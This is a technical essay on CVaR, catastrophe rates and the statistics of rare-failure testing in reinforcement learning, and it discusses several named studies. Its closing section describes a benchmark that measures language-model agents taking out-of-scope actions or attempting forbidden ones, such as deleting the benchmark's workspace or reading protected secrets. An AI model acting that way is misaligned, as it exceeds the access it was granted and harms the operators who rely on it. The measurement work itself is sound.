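A catastrophic episode loses 12 points of return, and CVaR multiplies that loss by 1/α. At α = 0.30 the loss counts as 40 points, the same total at which the two policies tied under a fixed penalty (12 points of lost return plus M = 28). At α = 0.10 it counts as 120 points, equivalent to a penalty of 108. In this example, a designer who uses CVaR to avoid choosing a penalty for catastrophes still sets one by choosing α.

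The usual α levels of 10%, 5% and 1% come from finance, and nothing about a driving or robot task makes them correct. A smaller α focuses the measure on worse episodes but leaves fewer of them to estimate it from. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* addresses this shortage with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the far tail of a distribution.

### When CVaR and the catastrophe rate disagree

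A clumsy policy for a delivery robot might never cause a catastrophe but still get the robot stuck in 10% of episodes. The robot then arrives late, for a return of 3. In all other episodes, the return is 12.

| Policy | Mean return | p | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 11.1 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Risky | 11.4 | 5% | 0 | 6 |

At α = 0.10 the risky policy has the better CVaR, although one in twenty of its episodes ends in catastrophe and none of the clumsy policy's do. This can happen because CVaR depends only on how low the returns are, while p is the rate of a specific event. If that event is an injury, most people would choose the clumsy policy, even though the risky one has the better mean return and the better CVaR at 0.10. The clumsy policy has the better CVaR only when α is below about 0.067.

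CVaR also depends on how severe catastrophes are, which p does not measure, so the two measures can rank policies differently. The rare-disaster policy has a lower catastrophe rate than the risky policy, 1% against 5%, but its CVaR is lower at every α because its catastrophes are so much more severe.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* states that "optimizing CVaR ensures the prevention of catastrophic outcomes". This claim is too strong. If only the clumsy and risky policies are available, a learner that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.10 chooses the one with the catastrophes. Even when catastrophes have the lowest returns, the learner accepts some of them if α is large enough, as it does when choosing between the risky and steady policies with α above 0.30.

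Catastrophe rate and average return conflict in Silva's experiments. Five cooperating agents defend a simulated company network against an intruder. They can reinstall a compromised machine, which removes the intruder but takes the machine offline. The downtime budget allows 50 reinstallations per episode. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO, and the suffixes MLP, GNN and GAT indicate the type of neural network. C-MAPPO-GAT adds limits on reinstallations and other disruptive actions. Silva defines a catastrophe by a threshold on security alerts.

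| Method | CVaR, α = 0.10 | Catastrophe rate | Episodes over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | −5,864 | 3.5% | 100% |
| MAPPO-GNN | −6,108 | 1.0% | 100% |
| MAPPO-MLP | −6,226 | 1.5% | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −9,694 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The method with the best CVaR has the highest catastrophe rate, and the method with the worst CVaR has the lowest. The catastrophe rates are rough estimates. MAPPO-GNN's 1.0% is one episode out of 100, so the order of the three unconstrained methods could easily be due to chance. The difference in downtime is too large to be due to chance, since MAPPO-GAT reinstalled machines about 355 times per episode and C-MAPPO-GAT about 15 times.

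A likely explanation is that frequent reinstallation raises the security reward, so agents that are not allowed to do it get lower returns even in episodes where nothing terrible happens, which lowers both their mean return and their CVaR. A reader who judged safety by CVaR of return would choose the defenders that overran the downtime budget in every episode.

### When the two measures agree

Suppose every catastrophe gives the same return b, every other episode gives the same higher return g, and α is at least p. Then

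CVaR_α = g − p(g − b)/α.

If g and b are fixed, CVaR falls linearly as p rises, so ranking policies by CVaR is the same as ranking them by p. Real returns vary more than this, and the two rankings can differ when g or b differs between policies.

First, catastrophes must produce the lowest returns. They don't always, as with the car that takes a corner faster by putting its wheels on the curb. If catastrophic episodes return more than ordinary ones, they can all fall outside the worst fraction α, and a rise in p may leave CVaR unchanged or improve it.

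The level α must also be close to p. If α is below p, the worst fraction contains only catastrophes, so CVaR can't show how common they are. At α = 0.01, a policy that returns 0 in 5% of episodes and one that returns 0 in 50% both have a CVaR of 0. If α is far above p, the worst fraction is mostly ordinary episodes, and catastrophes have little effect on CVaR. With g = 12, b = 0 and α = 0.10, doubling p from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers CVaR only from 11.88 to 11.76. A slight improvement in slow but harmless episodes could offset that drop. Since p is unknown before the test and differs between policies, no single α can suit every policy in a comparison. Reporting CVaR at several levels reduces the problem.

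A benchmark that records cost separately has a better option, which is to apply CVaR to cost. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) describes earlier work of this type, which kept the CVaR of a separate risk signal below a limit. High costs are bad, so the worst fraction is now the fraction with the highest costs. Three of the invented policies with a mean cost of 20 show the effect:

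| Policy | Episode cost | Pr(cost above 100) | CVaR of cost, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 20 always | 0% | 20 |
| Erratic | 200 in 10% of episodes | 10% | 200 |
| Breakdown | 1,000 in 2% of episodes | 2% | 400 |

The breakdown policy, which passed the 5% chance constraint, has the worst CVaR of the three.

A limit on the CVaR of cost also limits the catastrophe rate p, because VaR is never more than CVaR when both measure losses, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note. If a catastrophe is an episode that costs more than 100, and the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes is at most 100, then p is at most 5%. A limit on p does not limit the CVaR in the same way, as the breakdown policy shows.

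### Testing a method on its own measure

One objection to judging a CVaR method by CVaR is that the test favours it. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare planners that choose actions by CVaR with planners that choose by average or similar single-number estimates. They calculate CVaR for the second group only afterwards, to score the results. In all five test environments, three of them from earlier papers, the action with the best mean differs from the action with the best CVaR, so a critic could reasonably say that planners built for CVaR were bound to do well.

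The same objection applies to mean return, which favours methods that maximize the mean. No measure is neutral, so the test should match the claim. A method that is claimed to improve the worst tenth of episodes should be judged on those episodes. It can still fail this test, because learning from only the worst episodes wastes most of the data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* presents this inefficiency as a serious obstacle to optimizing CVaR.

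Trinh and colleagues' planners also optimize a different quantity from the one the test measures, because they reapply CVaR at each step of the plan, while the test applies it once to the total return. The two values can be very different. Suppose an agent gets two rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. The worst half of the totals consists of the 25% of episodes that return 0 and another 25% that return 1, so the CVaR of the total is 0.5. Taking the worst half at each step gives 0 for each reward, so the value is 0.

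Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, argue that objectives such as CVaR suit many high-stakes applications better than expected return. The case is strongest where each person faces only a few episodes. A passenger who takes one trip may get the worst outcome, even if the company's average over a million trips is close to the expected return.

Even so, the reply to the objection holds only if researchers also report mean return. A parked robot that returns 0 in every episode has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.10, which beats the rare-disaster policy's −8, but its mean return is 0 while the rare-disaster policy's is 10. Researchers should also fix α before the test, since the choice of α can change whether the risky or the steady policy scores better.

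The other safeguard is a catastrophe rate that doesn't depend on return. If a catastrophe is defined as a return below some threshold, p is another summary of the same low returns and adds little independent evidence. Trinh and colleagues instead count named events, such as bankruptcy in a betting game or a fall from a cliff. They describe this count as "an interpretable safety metric, not a replacement for CVaR". They also report that the planners without CVaR remained competitive on expected return.

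*DiffCVaR* (2026), which tests a CVaR-based method for robot navigation, classifies each trial as a success, collision or timeout and reports all three rates alongside average return. A collision is a physical event, so a method can't improve its collision rate merely by scoring better on CVaR. Two other measures, travel time and the closest distance to an obstacle, are averaged over successful trials only. A robot that collides in half its trials could still have a large average distance, so the collision rate has to be reported too.

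## Do methods that optimise for bad outcomes cause fewer catastrophes?

Training a learner on its worst outcomes only sometimes lowers its catastrophe rate. In a set of small planning problems published in 2026, planners that maximized CVaR cut the rate from as much as 60% to zero. In a network-security simulation from the same year, agents that learned from their worst episodes had a rate of 9%, compared with 1% and 1.5% for two ordinary methods. The results differ partly because the methods had different numbers of bad outcomes to learn from.

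### Learning from the worst episodes

A *policy gradient* method changes the policy's parameters directly, making the actions in good episodes more probable and those in bad episodes less probable. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor described a version for CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015). Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns.
2. Sort the returns and find q, the α-quantile, which separates the worst fraction α from the rest.
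3. Discard every episode that returned more than q.
4. Make the actions in each remaining episode less probable, in proportion to how far its return R fell below q.

In symbols, the parameters move in the direction

(1/αN) × Σ (R − q) × ∇ log Pr(the actions in the episode),

where the sum covers only the episodes with R ≤ q, and ∇ log Pr is the direction that makes those actions more probable. Since R − q is never positive, the update moves the other way.

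With α = 0.05 and a batch of 400 episodes, the learner learns from only 20 of them. If those 20 vary about as much as the full batch, their average is √20, or about 4.5, times as noisy as an average over all 400. To learn from 400 episodes, the learner would have to run 8,000 for every update.

A second problem arises when catastrophes are more common than α. Suppose a policy returns 0 in the 10% of episodes that end in catastrophe and 12 in the rest. A batch of 400 episodes contains about 40 catastrophes, so with α = 0.05 the worst 20 episodes all return 0. The quantile q is also 0, so R − q is 0 for each of them, the parameters don't change, and the policy doesn't learn to fail less often. With α = 0.20, the worst 80 episodes would include about 40 catastrophes and 40 successes, q would be 12, and each catastrophe would push the policy away from the actions that led to it.

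Failures in real tasks rarely all have the same return, so the update is rarely exactly zero. But if every episode below q is a catastrophe, the learner can only compare catastrophes with one another. It then tends to learn to make them milder, which improves CVaR but may not change p.

### Using the discarded episodes

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) studied how discarding good episodes can hinder learning. If a policy finds a safe strategy by luck in a few episodes, those episodes return more than q and are left out of the update. The learner can therefore stay stuck with a poor policy even though it has already found a better one. To prevent this, they start training with α close to 1, so that successful episodes count, and gradually lower it to the target. At the same time, they sample dangerous conditions more often, so that the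 learner sees how good strategies perform when conditions are bad. This sampling requires a simulator whose conditions the researcher can control.

Later work has tried to learn from every episode. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) mixes an ordinary policy, which maximizes mean return, with an adjustable one. Episodes with high returns can still train the ordinary policy.

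*Return Capping* keeps all the episodes but counts any return above a cap c as c. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the learner minimizes the average shortfall below a reference return c. An episode's capped return is c minus its shortfall, so maximizing the average capped return also minimizes the average shortfall. With the right cap, the best policy is unchanged. Under a cap of 10, an episode that returns 12 counts as 10, but the learner can still use it to learn which actions reach 10.

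### Predicting the whole distribution

*Distributional reinforcement learning* avoids discarding episodes in another way. For each action in each state, the learner stores a probability for each of many possible returns, whereas an ordinary value-based learner stores only an estimate of the mean return. After an action earns a reward r, the learner takes its predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies every return in it by the discount factor γ, adds r, and moves its old prediction toward the result. It chooses the action whose predicted distribution has the highest CVaR.

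If one action led to the steady policy's returns and another to the rare-disaster policy's returns, an ordinary learner would store an average return of 10 for both actions, while a distributional learner with α = 0.05 would calculate CVaRs of 10 and −28.

Good episodes now improve the prediction along with bad ones. But the lower tail of the prediction still depends on rare events, and an action that ends in disaster one time in a thousand will look safe until that happens. Errors in the stored distribution also matter more when α is small. If the stored returns are off by an average of 0.1, CVaR can be off by as much as 0.1/α, which is 2 points at α = 0.05.

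Trinh and colleagues apply the idea to *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a planner simulates many possible futures before it recommends an action. Their two planners, CATSO and PATSO, keep a record of simulated returns for each action in each state they reach. In every simulation, the planner

- draws a plausible distribution for each available action, with more variation where the record is short;
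- adds a bonus to the distribution's CVaR if it has seldom tried the action, and follows the action with the highest total;
- adds the resulting reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, to the action's record.

The value of a state is the average CVaR of its actions, weighted by how often the planner has tried them. CATSO rounds each return to the nearest point on a grid. PATSO stores the returns themselves and merges the two closest ones when it runs out of space. Trinh and colleagues prove that, apart from these approximations, the expected error in the starting state's estimated value is at most proportional to 1/√n after n simulations, so four times as many simulations halve the bound.

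### Five planning problems

Trinh and colleagues compared CATSO and PATSO with three ordinary planners on five small problems, using 50 seeds and 200 test episodes per seed. The table converts their average catastrophe counts into percentages. One of the ordinary planners is UCT, a standard planner that stores only means, and the other two had similar results to UCT.

| Problem and catastrophe | α | UCT: CVaR, p | CATSO: CVaR, p | PATSO: CVaR, p |
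|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure: the gamble fails | 0.25 | −10.0, 59.9% | 2.0, 0% | 2.0, 0% |
| Shortcut: a fall from the cliff | 0.05 | −14.6, 4.0% | 0.0, 0% | 0.0, 0% |
| Betting: bankruptcy | 0.25 | −16.0, 10.6% | −5.6, 1.0% | −13.7, 4.2% |
| Maze: a severe penalty from a guard | 0.25 | −0.13, 30.9% | −0.04, 0.7% | −0.04, 0% |
| Driving: the highest cost on a risky road | 0.05 | −31.7, 1.4% | −31.4, 1.7% | −28.2, 0% |

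PATSO had fewer catastrophes than UCT in all five problems, and CATSO had fewer in four. These are the clearest reductions in p among the 2026 studies discussed here.

The table of results in the paper omits mean return, but in the treasure problem the rules are simple enough to work it out. The safe choice pays 2. The gamble pays 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, so its mean return is

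0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × (−10) = 194.

The CVaR planners gave up 192 points of mean return to avoid a 60% chance of losing 10 points, which comes to 320 points per catastrophe avoided. They would make the same choice at any α below about 0.61. This would be the right decision if losing 10 points were intolerable, but few people who expected to play repeatedly would want this planner if it were an ordinary loss.

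The driving problem shows why CATSO didn't always help. Each stretch of road has a low, medium or high cost, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. For a highway, these costs are 1, 2 and 10, which average 4.8. Main roads also average 4.8, while lanes always have a cost of 4 and streets average 3.4. Minimising the average cost therefore already favours avoiding the most dangerous roads, which explains why UCT's catastrophe rate was only 1.4%.

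PATSO's CVaR of −28.2 is close to −28, the return from seven stretches of lane. If PATSO kept to the lanes, its average return was about −28 per trip, whereas seven streets would have averaged −23.8. CATSO's CVaR suggests that it mostly chose the same kind of route as UCT, even though it estimated the best achievable CVaR much more accurately than PATSO did, with an error of 1.4 against 5.1. An accurate estimate of risk at the starting point therefore didn't guarantee a safer route.

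Besides the choice of problems, two features of these tests favored the CVaR planners. The planners ran between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations on an exact model of each problem, so even an event with a probability of 2%, such as the wind that blows the agent off the cliff, could occur hundreds of times. The researchers also tuned α for each problem, then scored every planner's CVaR at the chosen level.

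### When the tail-trained agents did worse

Silva's network-security experiments gave the opposite result. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if its mean alert level exceeds 8, and interprets this as a coordinated compromise of several machines. CVaR-MAPPO uses the same update as ordinary MAPPO but gives weight only to the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch. The table compares it with two ordinary methods, the constrained method C-MAPPO-GAT, and two policies that learn nothing.

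| Method | Episodes (seeds) | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.10 | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-MAPPO | 100 (1) | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9 (9.0%) |
| MAPPO-MLP | 200 (1) | −3,937 | −6,226 | 3 (1.5%) |
| MAPPO-GNN | 100 (1) | −4,387 | −6,108 | 1 (1.0%) |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0 (0%) |
| Random actions | 140 (3) | −5,149 | −6,737 | 15 (10.7%) |
| No action | 140 (3) | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 (0%) |

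CVaR-MAPPO did worse than the two ordinary methods on all three measures, including the one it trained for. Silva attributes this to training that was too short to produce the variety of episodes the method needs. The results support this explanation, because they are so close to those of random actions that CVaR-MAPPO's agents seem to have learned almost nothing. The agents reinstalled machines 430 times per episode, about as often as random actions did (426).

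This is unsurprising given how few episodes CVaR-MAPPO may have learned from. If it uses batches of eight episodes, as Silva's most elaborate method (ACD³-GAT) does, its agents learned from one episode per batch, or only 12 in the whole run, whereas MAPPO-GNN could learn from all 100 of its episodes.

The 9% is therefore weak evidence that optimizing CVaR makes agents more dangerous. It comes from a single training run, and another ordinary method, MAPPO-GAT, had a rate of 3.5% in one set of runs and 6.3% in another with longer training. The episode counts in the table also match the lengths of the training runs, so the rates for the learned methods appear to describe agents that were still learning. The experiment shows that a CVaR method can fail to learn in the time it takes ordinary methods to make progress.

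The constrained method's catastrophe rate of zero is also hard to interpret. Silva attributes it to the limits on disruptive actions, which lower mean return but remove the catastrophic episodes. But agents that did nothing also had no catastrophes, and their mean return and CVaR were both slightly better than the constrained method's. The limits may simply have made the agents passive.

Oddly, a network with no defense also never reaches the alert level that is supposed to indicate a widespread compromise, while one whose defenders act at random reaches it in a tenth of episodes. Perhaps the defenders' actions cause more alerts, for example by forcing the intruder to attack the same machines again. Until someone checks this, the alert threshold is a doubtful measure of catastrophe, and a low catastrophe rate may not mean that the network was safer.

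ACD³-GAT combines limits with a term meant to emphasize the worst episodes, and had two catastrophes in 600 episodes and a CVaR of −11,074. It isn't a good test of tail optimization either. The published formula includes the full learning signal from the worst episode in each batch, then subtracts a tenth of it, which leaves that episode with 90% of its normal weight. If the program follows the formula, the method gives its worst episodes slightly less weight than an ordinary learner does.

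### Estimating the worst thousandth

Bad episodes become very scarce when α is very small. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* trains a policy for a CVaR level of 0.999, which means α = 0.001. Only 50 of 50,000 simulated episodes belong to the worst thousandth, and a few unusually large losses among them can change the estimate a lot.

The remedy is to use moderately bad episodes to estimate what the very worst ones are like. The method chooses a threshold u below the target level and records by how much each larger loss exceeds it. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution* if u is high enough. This distribution has two parameters: σ, which sets the scale, and ξ, which determines how quickly the probability of larger losses falls off. The method estimates both from the mean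 and variance of the excesses, and then calculates

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the probability of exceeding u divided by α.

Suppose that 5% of losses exceed u = 10, and that σ = 2 and ξ = 0.4. Then s = 0.05/0.001 = 50, and the estimated mean of the worst thousandth is about 45. With 50,000 episodes, this estimate uses 2,500 losses instead of only the 50 in the worst thousandth.

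Lowering the threshold u provides more data but makes the Pareto approximation less accurate. The learner chooses u automatically using a series of statistical tests, and if no threshold passes, it uses the plain average of the worst losses. An earlier version by Davar and colleagues (2025) had to recalculate the estimate once for every parameter of the policy. The new version computes all the derivatives together, which makes it practical for the main experiment's neural network, which has nearly 10,000 parameters.

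In that experiment, the agent has sold a financial option. If a share that starts at 100 stands above 140 after 63 trading days, the agent must pay the difference. The price rarely gets that high, but occasionally it jumps. Each day the agent decides how many shares to hold as protection. The researchers trained one policy with the plain CVaR estimate and one with the fitted tail. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the worst thousandth for a seller without protection.

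| Loss after hedging | Ordinary paths: plain, fitted | Extreme paths: plain, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31, −1.31 | 17.49, 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23, 6.11 | 49.22, 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09, 48.80 | 114.27, 84.36 |

On ordinary paths the two policies performed almost equally well, but on extreme paths the fitted policy's mean loss was 43% lower than the plain policy's. The paper reports no catastrophe rate, but its loss percentiles allow a rough comparison. If a catastrophe is a loss above 35.46, the fitted policy had one on 5% of the extreme paths. The plain policy had one on between 5% and 30% of them, because its 70th percentile loss was 27.12 and its 95th was 49.22.

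These rates apply only to the 0.1% of paths with the largest option payouts, which aren't necessarily the paths on which a hedged policy loses most. The researchers warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk. In four training runs per method, CVaR fell faster and more consistently at first with the fitted tail, but after about 20 of the 50 rounds the two methods had similar CVaR.

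It is also unclear whether a shortage of data explains the advantage. If it did, the plain policy should have caught up as the number of training paths rose from 50,000 to 400,000. The fitted policy had lower losses on the extreme paths at every training set size, but neither policy clearly improved with more data.

The approach also depends on moderately bad outcomes being informative about catastrophic ones. This is plausible for financial losses, which vary continuously, but less so for a robot that either crosses a bridge or falls off it. The rare-disaster policy returns either 12 or −188. Every loss above a threshold would exceed it by the same amount, so the variance of the excesses would be zero, and the formulas for σ and ξ, which divide by that variance, would be undefined.

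### How many catastrophes a CVaR learner accepts

Even a learner with unlimited data doesn't try to eliminate catastrophes. Suppose a safe policy always returns h, while a risky one returns g when it succeeds and b when it ends in catastrophe, with b < h < g. At a level α that is at least p, the risky policy's CVaR is g − p(g − b)/α. The learner therefore prefers the risky policy whenever

p < α × (g − h)/(g − b).

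With h = 10, g = 12 and b = 0, the right-hand side is α/6. At α = 0.10, the learner accepts any catastrophe rate up to 1.7% in exchange for two more points in successful episodes. To make it reject a rate of 0.1%, the designer would have to set α below 0.006. A policy gradient would then use only two episodes from a batch of 400.

A larger penalty for catastrophes would also lower the rate the learner accepts, even with α unchanged. With b = −188, the limit at α = 0.10 falls from 1.7% to 0.1%.

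The inequality helps explain the mixed results. In the shortcut problem, a catastrophe was far worse than most other outcomes, a safe route existed, and the planners could simulate the danger often enough to measure it. Under these conditions, optimizing CVaR eliminated the falls. In the driving problem, UCT already avoided most of the danger, which left little room for improvement.

In Silva's simulation, the agents had too few bad episodes to learn from, but more training might not have solved the problem. MAPPO-GAT caused catastrophes, but its CVaR was still much better than that of doing nothing (−5,864 against −8,984), so a perfect CVaR learner would choose MAPPO-GAT.

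## How many test episodes does a rare catastrophe require?

In Silva's network-security experiments, one ordinary method had one catastrophe in 100 episodes, a rate of 1.0%. A policy with a true rate of 5% would have at most one catastrophe in about 4% of 100-episode tests, and a policy with a true rate of 0.2% would have at least one in about 18% of them. One catastrophe in 100 episodes is therefore weak evidence about the true rate.

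Suppose a researcher tests one fixed policy in n independent episodes, each with the same probability p of a catastrophe. The number of catastrophes k then follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The estimate k/n has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

When the catastrophe rate p is small, the standard error of its estimate from n episodes is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Since np is the expected number of catastrophes, relative precision depends on how many catastrophes the test produces. A standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 100 catastrophes, which takes roughly 2,000 episodes if p is 5%, 10,000 if p is 1%, and a million if p is 1 in 10,000.

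### Three intervals for the same count

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that should produce intervals containing the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual textbook interval assumes that the estimate is normally distributed. It is k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with k/n replacing the unknown p in the standard error formula.

| Catastrophes | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
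|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 in 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

The normal interval fails worst in the first row. With no observed catastrophes, the estimated standard error is 0, so the interval has no width and implies that the policy is certainly safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same fault in tests of language models. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals had no width and others extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 1.

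Running more episodes doesn't reliably make the 95% normal interval more likely to contain the true catastrophe rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does in 94.5% of tests with 591 episodes, but in only 79.2% of tests with 592. The percentage drops because about 15% of tests have exactly one catastrophe, and their intervals end at about 2.96/n, where n is the number of episodes. At n = 592, that upper limit falls just below 0.5%.

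The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from k/n. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96.

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. For a test with k catastrophes, its upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer catastrophes is 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%, or 0 if k is 0. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is.

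Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues also recommend Wilson for small tests, but note that its coverage drops sharply at rates very close to 0, which is where catastrophe rates should be. For example, if the true rate is 0.17% and n is 100, the Wilson interval misses it whenever a catastrophe occurs, which happens in about 16% of tests. In those tests the whole interval lies above the true rate and overstates the danger, so the misses matter little to someone who only wants an upper limit. For a safety claim, the exact interval is easier to defend, and its upper ends in the table are almost the same as Wilson's.

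### The rule of three

A test without any catastrophes has a simple upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

(The table of intervals has 3.6% for 100 clean episodes instead of 3% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.)

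| Episodes without a catastrophe | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy for 50 episodes, and CRAX uses 128. A policy with no catastrophes in 50 episodes could still have one in every 18 episodes on average. Silva's do-nothing defenders had no catastrophes in 140 episodes, which is still compatible with a catastrophe rate of 2.1%.

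Showing that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing this test by causing at least one catastrophe. A test that allows one catastrophe needs about 47,000 episodes to support the same claim. The researcher has to choose between these tests in advance, because extending the test only after a catastrophe gives a bad policy a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing by luck above 5%.

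For driving, the numbers soon become impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that considers one at-fault accident worse than 100 million miles of faultless driving are good. The car is then worth deploying only if it has fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without an accident to show this. Stopping at 200 million would leave a 14% chance that a car exactly at the limit had shown no accident at all. (An appendix to the paper puts this chance above 50%, but the formula beside it gives 14%.)

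### Comparing two policies

A researcher who wants to know which of two policies is safer has two uncertain rates to deal with. If each policy runs for n separate episodes, the standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

Suppose the researcher uses the usual 5% significance level and wants *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The true difference must then be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

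n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 episodes per policy. With 500 episodes per policy, the power is about 25%, so about three tests in four would show no significant difference between a policy and one with twice its catastrophe rate.

| Rates compared | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
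| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Running both policies from the same starting conditions can reduce these numbers. A scenario that is hard for one policy is probably hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the researcher compares results scenario by scenario. In the best case, the 2% policy fails everywhere the 1% policy does and in a further 1% of scenarios, and about 780 scenarios are then enough. Bowyer and colleagues warn that pairing can increase the variance if the two sets of results are negatively correlated, which would happen if each policy tended to fail where the other succeeded.

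### CVaR has the same shortage

An estimate of CVaR averages only about αn episodes, so a test of 500 episodes at α = 0.01 rests on five of them.

The rare-disaster policy returns −188 in 1% of episodes and 12 in the rest, so its true CVaR at α = 0.01 is −188. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimate is the lowest return. If no disaster occurs, which has a 37% chance, the estimate is 12, better than the steady policy's 10. Over many such tests the estimates average about −115, so small samples make this policy look safer than it is.

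Fitting a curve to moderately bad outcomes, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* does, uses more of the episodes but adds assumptions. The method estimates the tail's shape parameter ξ, for which higher values mean that extreme losses are more common, as

½ − (mean excess)²/(2 × variance of the excesses).

This estimate of ξ is always below ½, however heavy the tail. If the true ξ is ½ or more, the estimate is too low, and the fitted curve may understate the worst losses. The goodness-of-fit tests can miss a poor fit if the sample is too small.

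### When episodes are not independent

All these calculations assume that each episode provides new evidence. Suppose a researcher runs a policy ten times in each of 50 driving scenarios and sees no catastrophe. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, all ten runs of a scenario are identical. The researcher then has 50 observations instead of 500, so the upper limit on p is 5.8%, not 0.6%.

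With some randomness, the answer lies in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario, and let m be the number of runs per scenario. The variance of the estimated rate is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent episodes. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so 500 episodes are worth about 135.

In real data, a *clustered standard error* makes this correction. For every pair of runs in the same scenario, it adds the product of the two runs' deviations from the mean. Bowyer and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem for language models, where several questions share a passage of text. In small tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors still missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own success rate had the right coverage at every test size they tried.

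Clustered standard errors also fail when there are no catastrophes, because every deviation is then 0. A simple alternative is to apply the rule of three to scenarios. The probability that a scenario produces at least one catastrophe in ten runs is at least p, so an upper limit on that probability is also an upper limit on p. With 50 scenarios and no catastrophes, that limit is again 5.8%.

Testing several policies on the same scenarios creates the same dependence. Tetteh and Fleming appear to have tested all their policies for each MetaDrive setting on the same 50 scenarios, so the 250 episodes on the medium setting covered only 50 road layouts. Training more policies would show how much policies differ on those layouts, but would provide no evidence about other layouts.

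### An agent under three schedules

A long test can contain many actions but provide very few observations. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that keep an online service running. Each run introduces about 60 faults over an hour, many of them overlapping, and calls the agent every two minutes to diagnose and repair them. A random seed sets the fault schedule.

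One of the benchmark's measures is *intervention risk*:

(actions outside the affected scope + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts).

The affected scope is the services the fault could have disturbed. Forbidden attempts include trying to delete the benchmark's own workspace or read protected secrets. Intervention risk is a share of actions, whereas a catastrophe rate is a share of episodes. An action outside the scope, such as restarting an unrelated service, may also do little harm.

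Tian and colleagues ran one agent, ReAct with the Kimi K2.5 model, on the same simulated shop under three schedules. Its intervention risk was 0.136, 0.593 and 0.250. An estimate from a single run could therefore be as low as about one out-of-scope action in seven or as high as about three in five.

Chance variation among independent actions doesn't explain the gap between the first two runs. The smallest counts that produce those ratios are 3 actions out of 22 and 16 out of 27. Their Wilson intervals, 5% to 33% and 41% to 75%, don't overlap, and larger counts would give narrower intervals. But actions within a run are probably related, because one wrong diagnosis can lead to several misdirected repairs. The effective sample size for estimating the agent's general behavior is therefore closer to the number of runs, three, than to the number of actions.

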